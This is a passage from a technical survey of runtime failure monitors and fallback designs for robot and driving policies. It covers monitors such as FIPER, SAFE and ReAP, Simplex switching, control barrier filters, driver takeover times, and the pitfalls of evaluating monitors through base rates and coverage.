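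Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. It caught 91% of the failures, on average 30% of the way through the run, but gave false alarms in 35% of the successful runs. If a failure could endanger people, they suggest warning when either score is high. With the same thresholds, that rule caught every failure but gave false alarms in 95% of successful runs. With a more conservative type of threshold, it caught 93% of failures and gave false alarms in 57% of successful runs.

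### A classifier on the policy's internal values

The monitor in *SAFE* uses the values in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into movements. When the policy π0-FAST fails at different tasks, these values tend to move into the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". In one run, the values entered this zone when the robot dropped a pot.

A small network learns to turn values computed inside the policy into a failure score. It trains on successful and failed runs, each with a single label for its outcome. This monitor adds less than a millisecond to each decision because the policy has already computed the values, but it requires access to the policy's internals.

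The researchers also tested the monitor in simulation on tasks it had not been trained on. It gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best competing method. They then recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm. In two of the published examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or after the object had slipped out of the gripper. Such a late alarm can prompt the robot to try again, but it can't prevent the robot from dropping a fragile object.

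### Predicting what a proposed action will lead to

*ReAP* describes a monitor that assesses the policy's proposed movements before the robot carries them out. It needs the camera images and the proposed movements, but not the policy's internals. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a *detector* on successful and failed runs. It compresses the current images into a list of 256 numbers, z(t), and turns these into a risk score between 0 and 1.
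2. They freeze the detector and train a *predictor*. From z(t) and the next H proposed movements, it estimates z(t + H), the numbers that the detector would compute from the future images.
3. The frozen detector turns this estimate into a second risk score.
4. The monitor warns if either score reaches its threshold.

Nobody has to mark the moment when a failure began. Every frame of a successful run has a target risk of 0. In a failed run of T frames, the target rises steadily:

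y(t) = t / (T − 1), for t from 0 to T − 1

The predictor is a simple *world model*, a network that estimates the results of given actions. Two other monitors from 2026 use the same idea. Foresight builds on a network already trained on video, and ContactGuard predicts the result of a grasp before the gripper touches the object.

ReAP's detector takes about 10 milliseconds. The predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy π0.5 needs to plan.

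### Setting thresholds from successful runs

All three monitors use alarm thresholds set from successful runs, which lets engineers limit the share of such runs that cause a false alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes the simplest method. Its monitor makes small random changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the altered copies disagree. Lee and Har record the highest disagreement score in each of 50 successful runs and use conformal prediction to set the threshold at the 49th smallest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

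Scores also change during a run, for instance because grasping looks riskier than moving through empty space. SAFE and ReAP therefore use a threshold that varies with time. They compute the average score curve of some successful runs, then add a band wide enough that only a chosen share of other successful runs ever rises above it.

Setting a separate threshold for each moment is simpler, but it gives each run many chances to cause a false alarm. With OpenVLA, separate thresholds lowered the balanced accuracy of ReAP's detector from 0.744 to 0.618. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing gives 0.5. FIPER's results above also used separate thresholds, so its mathematical limit on false alarms did not apply. With a band to which the limit does apply, FIPER caught 72% of failures and gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs.

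The guarantee does not cover missed failures. As Römer and colleagues point out, that would require examples of failure.

### A measure that rewards early warnings

Balanced accuracy gives full credit for a warning in the last frame of a failed run. Römer and colleagues therefore proposed a time-weighted measure, which *ReAP* uses in this form:

bTWA = ½ × (average of (1 − t/T) over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm)

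Here t is the time of the first alarm and T is the length of the run. A missed failure contributes zero. A monitor that warns a quarter of the way through every failed run and gives false alarms in 10% of successful runs scores ½ × (0.75 + 0.9) = 0.825. A monitor that never warns and one that always warns in the first frame both score 0.5.

The table compares ReAP with the best competing monitor for each policy. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten long simulated tasks, and RoboTwin consists of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The last three rows come from a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs per task.

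| Policy and task | Task success rate | ReAP's bTWA | Best competitor's bTWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 54% | 0.701 | 0.622 (SAFE) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80% | 0.780 | 0.758 (SAFE) |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 48% | 0.701 | 0.667 (novelty detector) |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 67% | 0.651 | 0.578 (SAFE) |
| π0.5, folding cloth | 60% | 0.603 | 0.624 (SAFE) |
| π0.5, stacking plates | 75% | 0.818 | 0.801 (SAFE) |
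| π0.5, picking up cubes | 50% | 0.718 | 0.668 (FIPER) |

In the real-robot trials, the researchers recorded the alarms without acting on them. This let them compare all the monitors on the same runs, but the trials do not show whether stopping the robot would have prevented any failures.

### What accuracy is worth when it comes late

On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, FIPER has a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP, 0.808 against 0.770. Its mean first alarm comes 81% of the way through a failed run, against 33% for ReAP. These means count a missed failure as an alarm at 100%, so they mix lateness with misses. Combining the published figures separates the two:

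| | ReAP | FIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 81% | 68% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 27% | 7% |
| Mean first alarm, caught failures only | 17% of the run | 73% of the run |
| Mean alarm time relative to the start of the failure | 8% of the run before | 49% of the run after |
| bTWA | 0.701 | 0.559 |

FIPER is more accurate than ReAP only because it raises fewer false alarms. In 100 runs with a success rate of 54%, ReAP would catch about 37 failures and interrupt 15 successful runs, while FIPER would catch about 31 failures and interrupt four successful runs.

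FIPER may be the better choice for a robot sorting plastic cubes, because a late alarm still alerts a person that the cubes need attention, and four needless interruptions are easier to tolerate than 15. For a robot carrying a full glass, an alarm half a run after the grasp went wrong comes too late to prevent a spill, however accurate it is.

The comparison puts FIPER at a disadvantage. OpenVLA normally produces the same movement each time it sees the same images, so the researchers had to add randomness to measure its uncertainty. With π0, which suits FIPER better, the two monitors had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.866 for FIPER and 0.865 for ReAP. On average, FIPER first raised an alarm 52% of the way through the run, and ReAP did so at 40%. The failure start times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated them from the recordings.

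ReAP's early warnings come more from its training labels than from looking ahead. With rising labels, the detector's first alarm came 45% of the way through the run on average, compared with 95% when every frame of a failed run was labelled 1. Adding the predictor brought the average forward only from 45% to 33%. With OpenVLA, the predictor looks just one movement ahead, and with π0, looking 30 movements ahead instead of 10 slightly lowered its score.

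The predictor performs worse without the correct proposed movements. With OpenVLA, the predictor alone scored 0.683. It scored 0.618 when given movements from a different run of the same task, and 0.520 when trained without any information about the movements.

The time-weighted measure also has a weakness, because it gives the most credit to an alarm in the first frame of a failed run, before anything has gone wrong. A monitor could earn this credit by recognising a task at which the robot often fails, without anticipating any particular mistake. This possibility is worth taking seriously because ReAP's score fell to 0.568 on three tasks left out of its training. The competing monitors scored between 0.523 and 0.556.

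### When a failure begins

SAFE's original training labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped a plate near the end. The monitor therefore learns to treat some normal behaviour as a sign of failure.

Ma and colleagues went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly departed from its task and, if it recovered, when. Labelling every run is slow, so they looked for a method that needs few such labels. Their monitor first learns from rough signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as very small movements or successive plans that contradict each other. It then selects the runs where its predictions are least certain, and people label only those, up to 15% of the total.

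For π0 on new tasks, this monitor scored a randomly chosen failing moment higher than a normal one about 90% of the time, compared with 77% for the better of SAFE's two versions. For OpenVLA, it was no better than SAFE. The rough signs alone were worse than guessing for π0, probably because a policy that keeps repeating the same failed grasp produces very consistent plans.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a monitor on runs labelled only by outcome, not frame by frame. Training uses two rules. First, the monitor's highest score in a failed run should exceed its highest score in a successful run by a set amount. Second, within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should exceed the average before it. For example, if the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the sharpest rise is from 0.2 to 0.8, and the average is 0.13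 before it and 0.85 after it.

For OpenVLA on new LIBERO-10 tasks, this monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.834, compared with 0.775 for SAFE. On new cube-handling tasks with a real arm, the figures were 0.914 and 0.797. Park and colleagues also tried asking a general vision-language model whether the robot was failing. That model was less accurate than the monitor and too slow to react to a slipping mug, taking 2.3 seconds per check instead of a thousandth of a second.

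### Changed scenes and instructions

Thresholds from successful runs are reliable only while conditions stay similar to those in the runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied how SAFE performs when they add clutter, change the objects or reword the instruction. To address the problem, they record extra runs with such changes and use them for both training and calibration.

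They measured success partly by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that are correct. On a real arm with π0-FAST, the extra runs raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81. With π0, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that always warned would have scored 0.73, because more than half of those runs failed and constant warnings were often correct. The monitor was therefore still weak, but F1 can also be high for a useless monitor when failures are common.

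Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method does not restore the mathematical guarantee and may not help with changes unlike those they recorded. It also takes extra robot time, though part of the training can take place in simulation. A monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one that used only the small set of real runs.

Lee and Har kept their thresholds unchanged while they moved objects, altered the background or changed the objects' appearance. Over 12 sets of altered tasks, their monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 0.760. In the hardest set, where objects had moved, it was 0.613, and the four competing methods scored close to chance. When a scene changes, a policy may wrongly repeat a memorised movement. In another set, π0.5 picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had stood during training. A policy can be confident when it makes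 such a mistake, although the monitor did warn before this one.

### Task failure and danger

These monitors predict whether a robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone or break something. Ma and colleagues count a robot as failing once it stops making meaningful progress. By that definition, a robot that stands still beside a cup is failing, although it harms nobody, while one that knocks over a kettle on the way to delivering the cup can count as successful.

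Most benchmarks for robot policies, including LIBERO-10, record only whether the task succeeded, which affects the monitor's training, calibration and testing. Under ReAP's labelling, the run with the kettle has a target risk of zero throughout, so the monitor learns that such movements are safe. If the run is in the calibration set and the monitor still gives it a high score, it can raise the alarm threshold. If the monitor warns during a similar test run, the warning counts as a false alarm.

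Labels from real robots can also fail to separate unsafe runs from unfinished ones. Lee and Har counted a run as a failure if the robot had not finished after 35 rounds of planning or if the run ended early for safety reasons, so their results do not show how many of the unsafe runs the monitor caught. Some newer benchmarks, such as LIBERO-Safety (2026), cover physical safety, but the published tests of these monitors did not use them.

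A high detection rate for task failures can't support a claim about injuries. Suppose a robot fails in 464 of 1,000 runs and injures someone in five of those failures. A monitor that misses all five can still catch the other 459 failures, or 98.9% of the total. A manufacturer could fairly claim that such a monitor lets the robot ask for help sooner or waste less time.

To claim that the monitor prevents injuries, the manufacturer would have to define harm separately, for example as exceeding a limit on contact force or on speed near a person, and label the test runs accordingly. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of dangerous runs, the manufacturer would need about 300 dangerous runs without a miss, by the rule of three. Nobody can stage these with real people, so most would have to come from simulation or from tests with dummies.

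## Turning a warning into a safe action

A warning prevents harm only if the machine has a response ready and enough time to carry it out. *Runtime assurance* covers designs that replace or change dangerous commands while a machine is running. The *Simplex architecture* is one of the best-known of these designs.

### Two controllers and a switch

A machine with a Simplex architecture has a capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a driving network, and a simple one that engineers can verify, such as a braking program. The monitor operates a switch that determines which controller moves the machine. Musau and colleagues compare this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

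Engineers don't have to prove anything about the capable controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they update the controller. They still want some confidence in the controller, since a car with a bad one would brake all the time.

Engineers must prove that the simple controller can keep the machine safe from the moment it takes over, in any state where that may happen, and that the switch acts before the machine leaves those states. The simple controller and the switch must also run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the capable controller, so if one computer runs all three parts, a crash could disable the protection too.

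*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Before the machine carries out a command, the backup proposes a sequence of further commands that should bring the machine to safety, and a program checks that sequence. If the sequence passes, the machine carries out the original command and stores the sequence; otherwise, it follows the last sequence that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network, but the checking program must still be proved correct.

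The switch must act while the machine is in a *recoverable* state, meaning one from which the fallback can keep it safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the machine could move before the next check. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 33.3 metres to stop. If the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the driving network could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in between, the car might cover 2 metres before the next check and then need 34.3 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act about 36.4 metres from an obstacle.

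Such margins depend on an accurate model of the machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The researchers repeatedly reversed the robot's steering commands to imitate a fault. In simulations that matched their model exactly, looking 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres from its path. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead kept it within 0.7 metres in every configuration, because the longer look ahead made up for effects that the model left out, such as wheel slip and slow motors.

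### A time budget

Suppose the same car, at 20 metres per second, is 60 metres from an obstacle. Stopping takes

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

which leaves 26.7 metres, or 1.33 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes work at full force. The table shows one way to spend that time, with invented but plausible figures.

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Take an image and recognise the obstacle | 0.2 s | 4 m |
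| Forecast the collision | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Wait for two more forecasts to confirm it | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Build up full braking force | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Total before full braking | 0.8 s | 16 m |

The car then stops 10.7 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor is slower and full braking starts only after 1.5 seconds, the car has covered 30 metres and has 30 left, but it still needs 33.3. It hits the obstacle at

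√(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 6.3 metres per second

The forecast was correct, but it only slowed the impact and did not prevent the collision. The time budget also shrinks quickly in worse conditions. It is 0.5 seconds on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and 0.3 seconds on a dry road at 25 metres per second.

Waiting to confirm a warning reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated car that hit a pedestrian because its monitor required three uncertain readings in a row before it intervened, and the uncertainty did not last that long. The result of a slow check can also be out of date by the time the check finishes. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) gives the example of a monitor that is still checking whether a car can cross a junction when the traffic light turns red.

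### The smallest correction

A full switch discards everything the learned controller was trying to do. A *safety filter* changes its command as little as possible. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number B(x) that is zero or positive in the states the filter allows. The filter accepts a command only if

dB/dt ≥ −α × B(x)

where dB/dt is the rate at which B would change under that command and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The inequality limits how fast the machine may use up its margin. Far from danger, B is large and the filter accepts almost any command. At the boundary B is zero and may not fall any further, so a machine that starts inside the allowed region stays there.

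Suppose a slow robot moves at exactly the velocity it is commanded to, and let B be its distance from a shelf minus half a metre. With α = 1 per second and B = 0.5 metres, the robot may approach the shelf at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If its policy commands 1.5 metres per second towards the shelf and 0.4 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. In general, a program searches for the permitted command closest to the original.

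For the car, B has to include the stopping distance:

B = d − v² / 12

where d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. Working out dB/dt turns the inequality into a limit on the car's acceleration:

a ≤ 6 × (αB/v − 1)

With α = 1 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car may keep its speed until B falls to 20 metres. It has to brake at 3 metres per second squared if B is 10 metres, and at its maximum of 6 if B is zero. A Simplex switch would wait until B was almost zero and then brake as hard as possible.

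Jäger and colleagues point out that a valid function B is hard to find for machines with complicated motion and limited brakes or steering. Sometimes no command satisfies every condition. Close to the boundary, small changes can turn the correction on and off many times a second, which wears out motors and brakes. Mixing the two controllers' commands gives smoother motion, but conflicting commands can cancel out. If the learned controller steers 10 degrees left around a post and the fallback steers 10 degrees right, averaging the commands sends the machine straight into it.

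Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added a filter of this kind to the robot policy π0.5 and measured how often a simulated arm hit moving obstacles. One version of the filter used only the obstacle's starting position, while the other updated all positions 20 times a second.

| Group of tasks | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, old positions | Collisions, updated positions | Finished without collision, no filter | Finished without collision, updated positions |
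|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% | 14.5% | 54.5% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% | 9.0% | 63.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 18.0% | 34.5% |

With old positions, the filter was useless in three of the four groups. The better version still allowed many collisions, because the inequality protects the robot only if the program has accurate obstacle positions and correctly identifies the object the robot is meant to touch. This version took 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each command, and it protected the gripper but not the rest of the arm. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports collision rates of 46% to 72% on two tasks with learned filters that worked from images.

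A filter can also help a robot complete its task, because a robot that knocks things over often fails at the task. In *VLSA* (2025), a similar safety layer raised π0.5's success rate from 50.9% to 68.1% in one setting.

### Blocking unsafe actions

*Shielding* suits machines that choose from a list of actions. If a car's planner proposes "overtake", "follow" and "slow down" while a lorry is coming, the shield removes "overtake" and lets the planner choose between the other two. Mallozzi and colleagues propose a design in which the monitor also reports each blocked action to the learning program, which learns to avoid it.

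A shield that checks only one step ahead can leave the machine with no safe action at the next step. A shield must therefore block every action that leads out of the recoverable states, even if the action does no immediate harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests combining the methods, with a shield to handle single bad actions and a full switch if the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

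### Where it is safe to stop

Braking to a halt is a good fallback for a warehouse robot, but it is dangerous in some places and for some machines. If the car in the example gets a warning 30 metres before a railway crossing and brakes fully, it stops 3.3 metres past the near edge, on the tracks. Driving on and stopping on the far side would be safer. The fallback therefore needs data on where the tracks are, which makes it harder to keep simple. Pulling over to the side of a motorway is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but the car has to steer and check for traffic while one of its parts may have failed.

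An aeroplane can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the automatic system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground rolls the wings level and pulls up. After that, somebody still has to fly and land the aircraft. A quadcopter can hover, but only until its battery runs out.

Fallbacks can also fail at the same time as the controller they replace. Suppose a driving network misses one obstacle in 1,000, and so does the emergency braking program. If the misses are independent, both fail in one in a million encounters. If a fifth of each system's misses happen because low sun blinds a camera they share, both fail in at least one in 5,000 encounters, which is at least 200 times as often. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, reduces this risk, and so does using a fallback that needs fewer measurements.

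### Handing over to a person

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from an automated car. In one analysis of 520 cases, the studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. These times end when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or brake pedal, not when the danger has passed.

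An average driver would take 2.72 seconds to begin to react. In the example with the obstacle, the car would cover 54 of its 60 metres in that time, leaving about 6 metres, far too little to stop. Many drivers would react even later, because the times are skewed, with some people much slower than average. Four car makers reported faster takeovers, averaging 1.14 seconds, but even that would leave only 0.2 seconds for sensing, forecasting and braking response.

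The studies in the review recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over, which is 100 to 300 metres at this speed. Few of the forecasts described so far are usefully accurate that far ahead. Handover therefore suits only problems that a car can detect well in advance, such as roadworks on a map. Drivers may also take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer.

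### Outcomes with and without intervention

*AutoAgent0* compares whole drives in a simulator full of unusual situations, such as animals on the road and blocked lanes. The researchers kept the driving network the same and added safety measures one at a time.

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Checks on each planned path, with braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
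| Better detection of people and objects added | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Recovery manoeuvres added | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Checking and braking removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because the car often stopped and stayed where it was. Better detection reduced collisions further and increased the number of successful routes. Adding recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, got more cars to their destination but almost tripled the collisions compared with braking.

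Other interventions did worse on a set of 160 routes. The network alone succeeded on 63.8% of them. A rule that braked when the distance to other vehicles became too short reduced the success rate to 55.6%, and a monitor that slowed the car whenever the network seemed uncertain reduced it to 46.3%.

The recovery results also depend on pausing the simulator while a vision-language model chose each manoeuvre. Each choice typically took about 4 seconds, during which a real car at 20 metres per second would travel about 80 metres. The paper acknowledges that its safety gains do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay.

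In *Safety with Agency* (2025), 83 people drove in a racing simulator with no help, with a filter that took over completely at the last moment, or with one that made the smallest correction. The smallest-correction filter significantly reduced failures (collisions and departures from the track) compared with no help. It also did slightly better than the last-moment filter, but that difference could have been due to chance.

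### Giving control back

The simplest rule returns control to the learned controller as soon as the machine is out of danger, but this can make control switch rapidly back and forth. Suppose a fallback takes over when a robot is 0.60 metres from its path and hands back control at 0.59 metres. If the faulty controller then drifts outwards at 0.2 metres per second, the fallback takes over again after 0.05 seconds. If the fallback instead hands back control at 0.20 metres, it takes over again after two seconds. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*.

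In Jäger and colleagues' robot, the fallback keeps control until a combined measure of position and heading errors falls below a set threshold. Lowering this threshold by 10% or 20% to add hysteresis made no consistent difference, probably because the fallback could recover from states well beyond the threshold. The robot had a slow fallback that could recover from more situations and a fast one that returned it to the path sooner. With a forecast half a second ahead, each fallback on its own kept the real robot within its 1-metre limit, but when the robot could switch between them, it exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions.

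A system that has returned to a safe position can still be unsafe if the cause of the problem remains. A car that returns to its lane with a blinded camera will soon leave it again, so the fallback should stay in control until someone has dealt with the fault. The learned controller must also be able to handle the state in which it takes over. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a correction that stays active until the car is back in a state that the original driving policy can handle. In a simulation based on a recorded hazardous situation, the policy's estimated ability to cope rose substantially after the correction.

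A learned controller may behave badly after an intervention if it never experienced one during training. *CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) added a program that reversed a simulated car whenever it got stuck. Adding this program to a driving policy trained without it lowered the reward, the score the policy had learned to maximise, in all three test scenarios. The researchers then trained a policy with the recovery program active, so that it learned to avoid getting stuck and to drive on after being reversed. This policy covered more distance, and in 9 of 20 runs on a roundabout it did not need the recovery program.

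## Measuring whether a monitor makes a system safer

Dangerous moments are rare in any machine that is good enough to use, so even an accurate monitor can be wrong nearly every time it warns. Suppose a car's monitor assesses one-second windows of driving, and one window in 10,000 precedes a violation. The monitor warns in 99% of those windows and in 1% of the others. In a million windows, it gives

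correct warnings: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

so only about 1% of its warnings are correct. In general, if p is the share of windows that precede a violation,

share of warnings that are correct = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless windows in which the monitor warns. To make half of the warnings correct, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

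### What frequent false alarms do

Over a million seconds, or about 278 hours, this car would have a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Neighbouring windows are similar, so many alarms would come in clusters, but the ride would still be unbearable if each cluster triggered hard braking.

Needless braking also endangers the traffic behind. Suppose another car follows 20 metres behind at 20 metres per second and can brake equally hard. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 30 metres before it starts to slow down, so it hits the car in front. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) notes that such collisions are frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles.

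If the monitor alerts a driver instead of braking, false alarms reduce trust. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the base-rate argument to collision warnings and noted that drivers dislike false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people start to ignore the alarm. It cites earlier research suggesting that an alarm may improve a person's performance only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

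Drivers find some false alarms easier to accept than others. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish random alarms, which a driver cannot explain, from alarms about situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. A warning about a child at the kerb may seem overcautious, but the driver can see the reason for it.

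### Misleading test sets

On a test set of 500 dangerous and 500 harmless windows, the same monitor would give 495 correct warnings and 5 false ones, so 99% of its warnings would be correct. If it had the same error rates on the road, 1% of its warnings would be correct.

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, but it can rank monitors in the wrong order. The monitor above scores 0.99. Another monitor catches 90% of dangerous windows and gives false alarms in 0.01% of harmless ones. It scores only 0.95, but in a million windows on the road it gives 90 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Most engineers would probably accept nine more misses to avoid 9,900 false alarms, unless each miss could kill someone.

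A test set can also contain clues that are useless in practice. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms. All 262 failed runs lasted until the time limit of 220 steps, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. One monitor counted how long the arm had gone without moving noticeably. Over whole runs, it scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success 98% of the time. Using only the early part of each run reduced this to 64%.

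### What an evaluation has to report

An evaluation needs to report both false alarms and missed failures, because either rate is easy to reduce at the expense of the other. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold after deployment. When it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs, it gave false alarms in 8.2% of them and caught 94% of failures. Adjusting the threshold after every run cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures.

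Engineers also need to compare a warning's lead time with the time the fallback needs. Time-weighted accuracy gives earlier warnings more credit but doesn't measure whether they are early enough. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this directly by saving the simulated robot's complete state every few steps and restarting it from each saved state. The robot either continued under its policy or ran a scripted recovery before continuing, in which the arm paused, released any object it was gripping and drew back.

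For one policy, 32 of 66 failed runs contained no moment from which either response had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. In the other 34, the last such moment typically came at step 64. The monitor that checked for a lack of movement flagged 88% of the failures, but its warning came at step 133 on average. The fallback, a scripted recovery, can also make success less likely. In tests with a deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable if the policy continued, but only 41 if it ran the scripted recovery first.

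Error rates measured under familiar conditions may not hold elsewhere. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new tasks the rate was 26.5%. The self-adjusting monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* kept its false-alarm rate between 8% and 9% in ordinary tests, but the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of change occurred at once.

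Finally, an evaluation has to count the harm that remains after the fallback has acted, including any harm the fallback causes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a monitor that checks possible emergency landing sites for a drone. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how many unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone finally landed. It sometimes rejected the only good site, and the drone then had to open its parachute wherever it was.

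### A safer controller in a less safe car

A monitor's measured performance also depends on the controller it watches. Terrosi and colleagues studied this in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network drove the car, while a separate monitor with hand-written rules tracked obstacles by LiDAR and could trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training, C1 to C5, and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios.

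They first recorded every trip without the monitor. If a trip ended in a crash, they replayed it and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the danger. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor (C2 / C5) | Coverage (C2 / C5) | Crashes per km with monitor (C2 / C5) |
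|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

Without the monitor, C5 drove more safely than C2 in all four kinds of traffic, but when both had the monitor, C5 crashed more often than C2 in all four. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more when both did. The same thing happened between two successive stages, C3 and C4, in traffic with twice as many pedestrians, although that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

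For example, a monitor might be good at detecting stopped cars but bad at reacting to people who step out from behind a parked van.

| Danger | Share the monitor prevents | Earlier controller: dangers / crashes | Later controller: dangers / crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 90% | 80 / 8 | 30 / 3 |
| Person steps out from behind a van | 20% | 20 / 16 | 30 / 24 |
| Total | | 100 / 24 | 60 / 27 |

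Training has removed 50 dangers that the monitor mostly handled and added 10 that it mostly misses. As a result, coverage falls from 76% to 55%, and crashes rise from 24 to 27. Lower coverage alone would not have made the car less safe. If the later controller had still caused only 20 of the dangers that the monitor mostly misses, the monitor would have prevented 31 of 50 crashes. Coverage would still have fallen, to 62%, but crashes would have fallen too, to 19.

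If engineers had measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The simulated car had 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. A measured coverage does not remain valid when the controller changes, unlike a mathematical proof that a fallback protects against any command. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every update.

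The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real car, so the study shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The study also left out crashes caused by false alarms, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was already imminent.

### Why the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Testing the controller and the monitor separately would take far fewer trials than testing them together. By the rule of three, it takes about three million trips without a crash to show that the whole system crashes on fewer than one trip in a million. It takes only about 3,000 trips without a danger to show that the controller causes one on at most one trip in 1,000, and about 3,000 staged dangers, all caught, to show that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but only if the monitor handles the controller's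 own failures as well as it handles the staged ones.

Suppose a car meets 90% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and both parts work worse in the dark.

| Time | Share of encounters | Controller fails | Monitor misses a failure | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Night | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
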